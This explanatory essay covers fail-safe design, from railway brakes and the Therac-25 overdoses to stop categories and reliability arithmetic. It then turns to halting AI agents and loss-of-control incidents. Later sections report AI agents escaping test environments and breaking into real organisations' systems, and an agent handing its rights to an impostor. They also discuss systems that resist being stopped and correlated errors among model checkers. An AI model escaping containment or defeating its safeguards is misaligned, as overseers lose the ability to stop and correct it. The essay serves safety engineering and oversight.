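# Fail-safe design for large computer systems, and the risk of giving control to automated networks

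## What a fail-safe is, and the argument for building one in

A fail-safe is a design feature that puts a system into a safe state when part of it fails. Trains, lifts and nuclear reactors have fail-safes, and so do many of the computer systems that run equipment or guard information. A system with a fail-safe can still fail, although people often use the term to mean that it cannot. Fail-safes matter more as institutions give computers the authority to release payments, set railway signals or deliver doses of radiation.

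A failure is the loss of a part's ability to do its job. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. A safe state is a condition in which the system does no serious harm even if nobody acts. The railway air brake illustrates all three. Compressed air in a pipe along the whole train holds the brakes off, and each carriage carries its own reservoir of air. If a hose bursts or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure in the pipe falls, and a valve on each carriage releases air from the reservoir to apply the brakes. The failure is the burst hose, the hazard is a moving train that nobody can stop, and the safe state is a train at a standstill. In an earlier type of air brake, the driver sent air down the pipe to apply the brakes, so a burst hose left the train with no brakes.

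A fail-safe protects only against the failures its designers had in mind. A train carriage that stands long enough can lose the air in its brake reservoir, and a drop in pipe pressure then no longer applies the brakes, so crews also set handbrakes on parked trains.

The safe state depends on the hazard, and one device may face two hazards that require opposite states. An electrically locked door must open in a fire and stay shut against a thief. If an electromagnet holds the door, a power cut releases it, and engineers call the lock fail-safe. If a spring pushes the bolt shut and only electric power draws it back, a power cut leaves the door locked, and the lock is fail-secure. A lock with a battery that keeps it reading badges and responding to the fire alarm during a power cut is fail-operational. Its designers built it to keep working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous.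 A badge reader is fail-silent if it sends no signal, rather than a wrong one, when it detects an error in its own circuits. A system is fault-tolerant if faults in some of its parts do not interrupt its service, as when a door controller takes readings from three smoke detectors and follows any two that agree. Designers often use fault tolerance to make a system fail-operational. Many public buildings have a cheaper solution to the problem of fire and theft, a push bar that opens the door from the inside while the outside stays locked.

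In computer security, the equivalent idea is fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965. The system refuses access unless someone has expressly granted it. This makes mistakes easier to notice than allowing access unless a rule forbids it. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains and gets it repaired, whereas an error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, which nobody notices in normal use. Refusing by default also protects the files that the designers of a large system didn't think about carefully enough. Doors that work this way are called fail-secure, and the computer default shares their weakness, since it can endanger a patient by locking a doctor out of the patient's record in an emergency.

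### The Therac-25

An interlock is a device that physically or logically prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold. Makers of radiotherapy machines traditionally used electromechanical interlocks. The Therac-25, marketed by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) from late 1982, relied much more on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

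The machine treated shallow tissue with electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about a hundred times as strong, because the cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed many of them. The filter and the magnets that spread the electron beam sat on a turntable. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it reached the patient without being spread or filtered.

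On the older Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks kept the machine from operating unsafely; the computer was there for convenience. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25. It designed the new machine without many of the interlocks, though accounts of the case often say it removed them. Software moved the turntable and checked its position. The machine had a system to cut its power after a hardware malfunction, but it had no independent check on the software. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 also left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, and gave no justification for the figure.

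At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, which was standard practice, and after four such attempts called a technician, who found nothing wrong. AECL later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, where a typical single dose is about 200. According to Leveson and Turner, the chambers that measured the radiation could not cope with so dense a beam, so they saturated and gave a low reading. Unlike a fault in an air brake, which itself triggers the protection, this fault produced a reassuring number.

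AECL suspected a faulty microswitch. It could not reproduce the failure, but it changed the switch and announced that the new arrangement was at least five orders of magnitude safer. The Canadian radiation authority and a consultant to the clinic both recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position. AECL did not install one at the time, and four more overdoses followed, at Yakima in Washington and Tyler in Texas. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not insist on a hardware interlock for the turntable until February 1987. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if the radiation reaches an unsafe level, regardless of the software.

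The most telling evidence comes from the older Therac-20, which contained the same software error that investigators found behind the Tyler deaths. Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Nobody was hurt, and nobody knew about the error until after the accidents on the newer Therac-25. The machines differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the difference in outcomes is hard to explain without the interlocks. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the software alone, since poor testing, cryptic error messages and AECL's failure to follow up complaints all contributed. They advise against removing standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years later, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. These backups may therefore fail along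 with the systems they back up.

### Degrees of delegated authority

The Therac-25 was a single machine, whereas a large information system is a set of computers, often in many places, that stores, processes and passes on information for an institution whose staff then act on it. An automated network is a set of connected computers that issue commands as well as information. A hospital's patient records are an information system, but if the same computers also set the rates of the infusion pumps, the hospital has an automated network. An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools, accounts or equipment so that it can act as well as answer questions. Adding one can turn an information system into an automated network without any new machinery on the wards.

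Delegated authority is the power to act that an institution gives to an automated system. A bank's fraud detection software, for example, might have any of four degrees of it.

| Degree of authority | What the software does about a suspicious payment | If no employee responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advises | Flags the payment | Nothing happens |
| Acts after approval | Proposes to freeze the account, and does so once an employee agrees | The account stays open |
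| Acts unless vetoed | Gives ten minutes' notice, then freezes the account unless an employee objects | The account freezes |
| Acts alone | Freezes the account at once | The account freezes |

The large step is from approval to veto. When the responsible employee is absent or overworked, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that is only subject to veto goes ahead. Neither default is always right. For the emergency shutdown of a reactor, acting without permission is safer. The formal degree of control also doesn't settle how much control a person has in practice. The Therac-25 acted after approval, since an operator commanded every treatment, but the operator had no way of knowing what the machine would deliver.

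### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960, Norbert Wiener was already questioning whether people can intervene in time. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. His paper in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the assumption that people can interfere with a machine at any moment because they made it (Wiener, 1960).

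Wiener argues that because machines perform some tasks far faster than people can follow, we may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished, when criticism is too late to matter. Similarly, a driver may see a wall but be unable to stop before hitting it. Wiener adds that the power to stop a machine is useless without the knowledge that it needs stopping. He compares the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," he writes. The operator at Hamilton had a working console but did not know that the machine needed stopping, because the display read "no dose".

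Wiener then argues that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they should be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they actually want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games may win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

Part of Wiener's evidence was that checkers programs could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of learning. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, replied in September 1960 that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Today in Science History). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by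 rules the programmer laid down.

Samuel has the stronger argument about whether machines have a will, at least for the machines of 1960. But Wiener's argument depends on speed, missing information and a badly stated purpose rather than on a will, and Samuel's formula is compatible with all three. A programmer had put the errors into the Therac-25's software, for example. Samuel also made an exception for "an infrequent case of malfunctioning", which is the case a fail-safe is designed to handle. The two men may have agreed more than the exchange suggests. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener located the danger in people and called it "essentially intellectual laziness".

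Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field no threat to man. He had not changed his mind by *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), where he judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. This seems a fair verdict on those two decades, but Samuel also noted that computers had mainly stored and processed information, and that the automatic factory Wiener imagined did not fully exist. Institutions had mostly kept their computers at the lower degrees of authority, so Wiener's fears had not been tested much.

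### The argument in seven premises

Put together, the engineering and Wiener's worry about control yield an argument that applies to any automated system with authority over important things.

1. Authority turns failure into harm unless the system has a safe state. A faulty program that only advises gives bad advice; a faulty program that controls a beam burns someone.
2. No safeguard is perfectly reliable. Each has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when someone needs it, and a common-cause failure (one cause that disables several safeguards at once) can defeat a whole set.
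3. Failures spread in connected systems, above all under tight coupling, where the connection between parts is so direct that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.
4. Human supervision is not enough. People are slow, they often lack the information they need, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.
5. A system that pursues a goal may defeat its own safeguard, because a halt would keep it from the goal.
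6. Institutions hand over control under pressure and find it hard to take back.
7. Whoever controls the system, or its off switch (any means of halting it while it runs), gains power over the people who depend on it. The result can be a concentration of power: a shift of the ability to decide for others into fewer hands, with fewer checks.

Safeguards must therefore be in place before authority is handed over, and no person or body should have sole authority over them.

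The argument calls for protection before automation mainly because control is hard to take back. If institutions could easily take it back, they could automate first and add protection after the first accident, as AECL in effect did. The demand for divided authority comes mostly from the premise about power, since an off switch controlled by one person does not restrain that person. Computer security has long divided authority on a small scale. If a lock needs two keys, held by different people, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. However, if an emergency stop needs both keys, one absent or unwilling holder can prevent it.

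A reader who sides with Samuel will object most to the idea that a system might defeat its own safeguard. The argument for building in a fail-safe still holds without that idea. The Therac-25 pursued no goal and resisted nobody, but a hardware interlock would still have been worth having. Rejecting the idea only removes a reason to protect the safeguard from the system itself.

Another objection is that waiting for safeguards also harms people, because patients go untreated while a radiotherapy machine stands idle. Leveson and Turner concede that science and engineering alone cannot settle when to forbid a device that is also saving lives. In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment on the Therac-25 until the company had completed an approved set of corrections. Leveson and Turner note that the FDA still allowed clinics to treat a patient, with extreme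 caution, if the patient's need outweighed the risk.

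## Stopping safely, and systems that cannot simply be stopped

The argument for building in a fail-safe assumes that a system has a safe state to fall back on. A train is usually safe at a standstill, but a plane in flight has to keep flying until it can land. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air finish their flights, as Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Many systems can stop safely, but only in a particular way or place, or once something else has taken over their work.

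### Stop categories

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to brake the machine, then cuts the power once the machine is at rest. A category 2 stop brakes the same way but leaves the power on.

Cutting the power at once is often not the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy lathe spindle may coast for a long time after losing power, whereas its motor could have braked it in seconds. A hoist that loses power drops its load unless a spring clamps a brake onto the drum. A category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, suits a pause, such as when a robot arm holds a part still while a worker fastens it. Designers are not allowed to use it for an emergency stop, because a fault could start the machine moving again.

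Software has rough equivalents. Unplugging a server is like a category 0 stop and may leave a record half written, while an orderly shutdown lets the server finish writing first. Suspending a program isn't enough to make it safe, because it stays in memory with all its passwords, ready to resume.

### Four kinds of interruption

The stop categories apply to a single machine. Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University, considers a wider range of systems and asks who may stop each one, and on what evidence. He distinguishes four kinds of interruption, typified by the escalator, the process plant, the railway and the AI agent.

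The escalator is the easiest to stop. Anyone can see that a rider is in trouble, anyone may press the button, and pressing it usually makes the riders safer. An abrupt stop can still injure people, so ordinary stops use a "glide stop", which slows the steps gradually.

A process plant, such as a refinery, holds materials that are hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the leak or explosion that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, and an automatic system intervenes if a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit.

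On a railway, stopping one train can endanger the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail. A driver whose wheels set one off had to stop, and if no other signal followed, he had to treat the lack of one as a danger signal. Where a train stops also matters. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations does not apply the brakes, so the driver can decide whether to stop there or carry on to a platform where people can get out safely.

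An AI agent depends on a model, software that carries out the model's instructions, outside services and hardware, and these often belong to different companies. Stopping one part may leave the rest running, and no single company can stop them all. Perez adds that a capable agent, unlike an escalator, refinery or train, may resist being stopped.

Perez does not rank these strictly, because a refinery and a railway are difficult in different ways and real systems can combine several kinds. If an AI agent ran a refinery, someone would have to halt the agent and shut the plant down in the right order.

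### Protective actions that did harm

On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few handbrakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. That locomotive caught fire. Perez recounts that firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. The air then leaked out of the brakes, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down the burning engine was a sensible response to the fire, but the train needed a running engine to stay safely parked.

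In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis. Perez compares the suspension with the grounding of the 737 MAX.

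Pulling over is the right response to most minor collisions, because a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. With a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay put. The designers had provided for both responses, but the software misread the crash and chose the wrong one. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct this. A fail-safe with several safe states therefore depends on the system's assessment of the situation, which may be what has failed. The Therac-25 had a similar weakness, because its ion chambers gave a low dose reading when saturated.

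On 20 December 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in San Francisco and added to traffic congestion, though they harmed nobody directly. A fire at a substation had cut power to about 130,000 customers and put out many of the traffic lights. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars could also ask a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited where they were, and Waymo suspended its service.

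A stationary car is a reasonable safe state for the people inside it, but many cars stopped at junctions during a blackout can hold up buses and fire engines. Waymo had designed its cars as if they could simply be stopped, like Perez's escalator, but stopping many of them at once caused the kind of problem Perez describes for railways.

### The always/never dilemma

Waymo announced that it would update its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively. This should leave fewer cars stranded, but it also makes a car more likely to go when it should wait. Designers of nuclear weapons face the same trade-off with far more at stake. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, whether through accident, theft or a disobedient crew. Each safeguard against one of these failures tends to make the other more likely.

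Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a lock on the weapon has a 1 in 100 chance of staying shut when it should open, and the same chance of opening when it should stay shut. (The figures are only for illustration, and they assume that the locks fail independently of one another.)

| Arrangement | Weapon fails when ordered | Weapon works without an order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One lock | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
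| Two locks, both must open | About 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two locks, either is enough | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 in 100 |
| Three locks, any two are enough | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

Adding a second lock makes wrongful opening a hundred times rarer but doubles the chance of failing to open when ordered. With three locks, any two of which are enough, both errors are rarer than with one lock, so reducing one error need not increase the other. This only works for random faults. The third lock doesn't help if the crew never receives the order or a thief has learned how to open all three.

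A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that partly protects against unauthorised use. The weapon cannot be armed until someone enters a code, which the crew does not hold. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, where an ally's soldiers or a rogue officer might have seized a weapon. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

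The lock makes "never" more certain but "always" less certain, because the weapon is useless if an enemy destroys the headquarters before it can send the code. It also doesn't prevent a launch on a mistaken order from a president who has the code. Military commanders may resent the loss of reliability. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set a similar code on those missiles to eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

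Designers have done better with accidents. Modern American weapons contain a part called a weak link, which fails early in a fire and disables the weapon before the heat can damage the locks. This barely reduces readiness, since a weapon that is already burning is unlikely to be needed. The dilemma eases when designers can find a physical condition, such as extreme heat, that separates cases where the system should work from cases where it should not.

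### Stopping an AI agent and undoing its acts

An AI agent usually works in many small steps, and some of them are final. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and the agent instructs the bank to send £40,000 to an account number that a fraudster has planted in an invoice. Two seconds later an employee notices and halts the agent. The agent stops, but the bank already has the instruction and carries it out. If the payment is instant, the money arrives within seconds, and recovering it depends on the receiving bank and perhaps on a court.

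Halting the agent can cause a second loss. If the agent stops after sending the instruction but before recording it, the invoice will still appear unpaid when someone restarts the agent, and the agent may pay it again. Programmers prevent this by giving each payment a unique number so that the bank ignores a repeat, but this doesn't recover the first payment. It would have helped more if the bank had held payments to new accounts for an hour, because the employee could then have cancelled the payment as well as halting the agent.

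Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent. At each of them, something can carry on.

| Place of the halt | What stops | What remains | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Links to tools and services | Use of a tool | The program may retry or find another route | Institution using the agent |
| The program's server | The program | Someone can restart it elsewhere | Institution using the agent, or cloud company |
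| The model's servers | The model's answers | The program, with requests already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Access to computing power | Chips already bought, which export controls don't reach | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment | Effects on other systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

The links to tools and services are a good place to stop a model because it cannot do anything by itself. To send an email, it produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account sends it. Perez points out that revoking the program's password or closing its connection works whatever the model produces. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued guidance in August 2026 that covers cutting a system's network access and its links to infrastructure. An agent without those links can keep computing but can affect very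 little, though cutting them does not recover the £40,000 already lost.

The always/never dilemma also applies to the off switch, which should always work for the owner and never for an impostor. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. He concludes that a halt needs a check on who ordered it, and that this check should run outside the agent.

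### Systems that have spread

All six places are useful only to people who know which system is causing the harm and who runs it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it had come from, according to Perez, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The same difficulty had arisen in *Infinite Potential*, an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, published in October 2025. Participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

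A model is harder still to stop once other people have copies of it. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that the spread of models could make controlling them impossible. One remedy they list is a model that runs only on particular hardware, but they judge that this technology does not yet have a working prototype. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of advanced AI, yet they found that most of the plans they examined depend on at least some technology at that early stage.

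*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a preliminary RAND study, examines what the most extreme measures might achieve against a hypothetical AI that is spreading around the world and threatening people on a large scale. It considers only measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

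One such measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, so data centres might survive an attack that wrecked the grid around them. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike.

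The United States could instead try to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and traffic would still travel by other routes. Vermeer also notes that a shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate.

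His remaining option is to release other software against the AI, either programs that multiply and use up its computing power or a second AI that hunts it down. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than his other options, though still highly speculative. It could also leave people with more software they cannot stop. An off switch in the multiplying programs would let people remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional.

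Vermeer's findings don't show that present AI agents are unstoppable. He assumed an AI that could survive without human maintainers, and he left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he considers better when people know where the target is. But the study makes it hard to believe that governments have a drastic last resort that would make up for missing safeguards. He concludes that prevention and planning before a crisis matter most.

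### The objection that the switch causes the disaster

Like shutting down the internet, shutting down AI that essential services depend on may do great harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that failures of advanced AI could cause widespread disruption as institutions build it into infrastructure. A critic of off switches can argue that deliberately halting the AI would cause the same disruption. A vetoed Californian bill on AI shutdowns would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

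The objection is strong when the only choices are on and off. A hospital whose AI sets the rates of its infusion pumps should not cut power to the pumps, but it can take milder measures. It can slow the software down by limiting it to small changes in each rate, require a nurse to approve every change, or disconnect the software from the pumps. If the software is disconnected, each pump should keep running at the last rate a nurse confirmed, and nurses should be able to set new rates by hand. The pumps are then fail-operational, meaning that treatment continues when the AI stops.

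Graded measures only work if someone has built them in beforehand. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez reports.

Another problem with the objection is that a power cut, a software fault or an attack can halt an AI system without anyone touching a switch. If a hospital cannot function for an hour without its AI, it is already in danger, and leaving out the off switch does not remove that danger. The switch does add the risk that someone uses it by mistake or with bad intent, which is a good reason to control access to it. The fallback is also expensive, because the hospital must keep equipment and trained staff that it rarely needs.

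A fallback should not depend on AI, since whatever stops the main system may also stop a similar one. It also has to last until the service returns, which may be long after the halt. Perez imagines an AI that controls a country's electricity and diverts so much of it to its own computing that the desalination plants shut down. Even after the AI is halted, the plants need days to recover, and the population has no other water. In September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity with no AI involved. A reservoir with enough water to last until the plants recover would help in either case.

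## How far a safeguard can be relied on

Most safeguards stand idle until something goes wrong, so a fault can stay hidden until the safeguard is needed. A reservoir, for example, helps in a water shortage only if it is full, and nobody may have checked it for months. Engineers measure this risk as the safeguard's probability of failure on demand.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For safeguards that have to act no more than about once a year, the levels correspond to these probabilities:

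| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
| --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For safeguards that work continuously, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead. SIL 4 then requires fewer than one in 100 million hours.

### The arithmetic of hidden faults

Suppose a relief valve develops hidden faults at a rate of r per year, and technicians find and repair them only when they test the valve every T years. At time t after a test, the chance that the valve has a fault is about rt, if rt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to rT just before the next. An emergency is equally likely at any time between tests, so the average probability of failure on demand is half the maximum, or rT/2. A valve that develops 0.1 faults a year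 and is tested once a year fails in about 5% of emergencies.

A second valve, tested on the same day, reduces the risk a great deal if its faults are independent of the first valve's. The chance that both have faults at time t is then (rt)², which averages (rT)²/3 between tests, or about 0.33%. This is higher than the 0.25% given by squaring one valve's average of 5%, because both valves are most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the test.

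In practice some faults affect both valves. The same corrosive fluid may damage them, or a technician may set both to the wrong pressure. If a fraction b of each valve's faults are common-cause failures that disable the other valve too, the probability that the pair fails is about

((1 − b)rT)²/3 + brT/2

The first term is the chance that each valve has a separate fault. The second is the chance that a shared fault has disabled both, in which case the second valve adds no protection.

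| Arrangement | Fails on demand | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One valve | 5% | SIL 1 |
| Two valves, no shared faults | 0.33% | SIL 2 |
| Two valves, a tenth of faults shared | 0.77% | SIL 2 |
| Two valves, half of faults shared | 2.6% | SIL 1 |

Even when only a tenth of the faults are shared, those shared faults account for most of the remaining risk. Adding a third valve with the same weakness lowers that risk from 0.77% to 0.52%, and adding more valves can't bring it below 0.5%. Testing the original pair every six months instead lowers it to 0.32%, as long as the test finds every fault and the technicians don't introduce new ones.

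### Programs that fail together

Every copy of a program contains the same errors, so running a second copy doesn't protect against them. In N-version programming, separate teams write different programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system follows the majority. Swedish State Railways used two such programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

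A majority vote is most valuable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs do. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They accepted a program only after it had passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

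Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, and in two of those cases eight did. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in only about 130 cases.

The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made the same errors, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several errors with others. Knight and Leveson warned that they had studied only one small problem and that the result might not extend to other programs.

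Language models have since made extra versions of a program easier to produce, and people have begun to experiment with the method again (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Many developers also use one language model to check another's work, which relies on the same assumption. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models and questions that were mostly harder to guess, the figures were 42% and 13%.

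Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but buying from different companies does not always prevent this. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between them. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so replacing a checker with a more accurate model may make the check less independent.

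A model that checks another model's work tends to approve the mistakes it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The researchers recommend calibrating each checker against known correct answers.

Random guessing is a lenient baseline for judging how often two models make the same mistakes, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people probably choose the same ones too. Exam questions are also a poor substitute for observing an agent at work. But a checker is most useful for catching tempting mistakes, and two models are likely to share them.

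### What testing can show

If a safeguard works in n realistic trials in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure on demand is below about 3/n. If the true probability were 3/n, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, which is about 5%. A claim of SIL 2 therefore requires about 300 successes in a row, and SIL 4 requires about 30,000.

Some requirements are far stricter. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is not enough for a good estimate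 of the failure rate.

Engineers can estimate a program's reliability by repairing errors as they find them and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier debugging experiment. To reach a rate of one failure in a billion hours, programmers would have had to remove about 17 errors from one of the programs. Finding the last of these would have taken 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use.

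Engineers cannot avoid long periods of observation by having several programs vote on each result. Suppose three programs run once a second and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to observe pairs of programs for about as long as they would have to observe the whole system.

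In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly found that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often near or beyond what they can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that they had been responding to demands for fewer than one failure in a billion hours. AECL's unjustified estimate for the Therac-25's computer was even more extreme.

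These limits favour a separate, simple safeguard over a control system that supposedly never fails. If a control system fails dangerously once in ten years, and the safeguard behind it fails one time in 1,000 when needed, an accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. Both figures are modest enough for engineers to test. The calculation holds only if the safeguard fails independently of the control system, which is a good reason to build the safeguard from different parts and keep it simple enough to inspect.

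### Safeguards as targets

The arithmetic so far applies only to faults that arise by chance, but people can also attack a safeguard deliberately. In 2017, intruders reached the controllers meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia if conditions became dangerous. They installed malware, later named Triton, that could have let them disable this protection. The controllers detected an error, apparently because of a mistake in the malware, and shut down part of the plant. The investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

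A valve that fails in 5% of random emergencies may fail in every emergency that an attacker causes, because the attacker can disable it first. Testing the valve more often doesn't solve this, since the attacker can wait until a test is over. Plants try to keep safety controllers on a separate network, and some controllers have a physical key that blocks changes to their programs. At the Saudi plant, staff had reportedly left the key in the position that allowed changes.

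### Isolation that nobody had checked

A safeguard may also be missing from the start. In 2026 Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could break into computers, in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts described the environments as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments*.

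Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests but missed some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company found a fourth incident that had occurred in January. The isolation had therefore been failing for about six months before anyone noticed. Trying to load a public web page from inside each environment would probably have revealed the connection on the first day.

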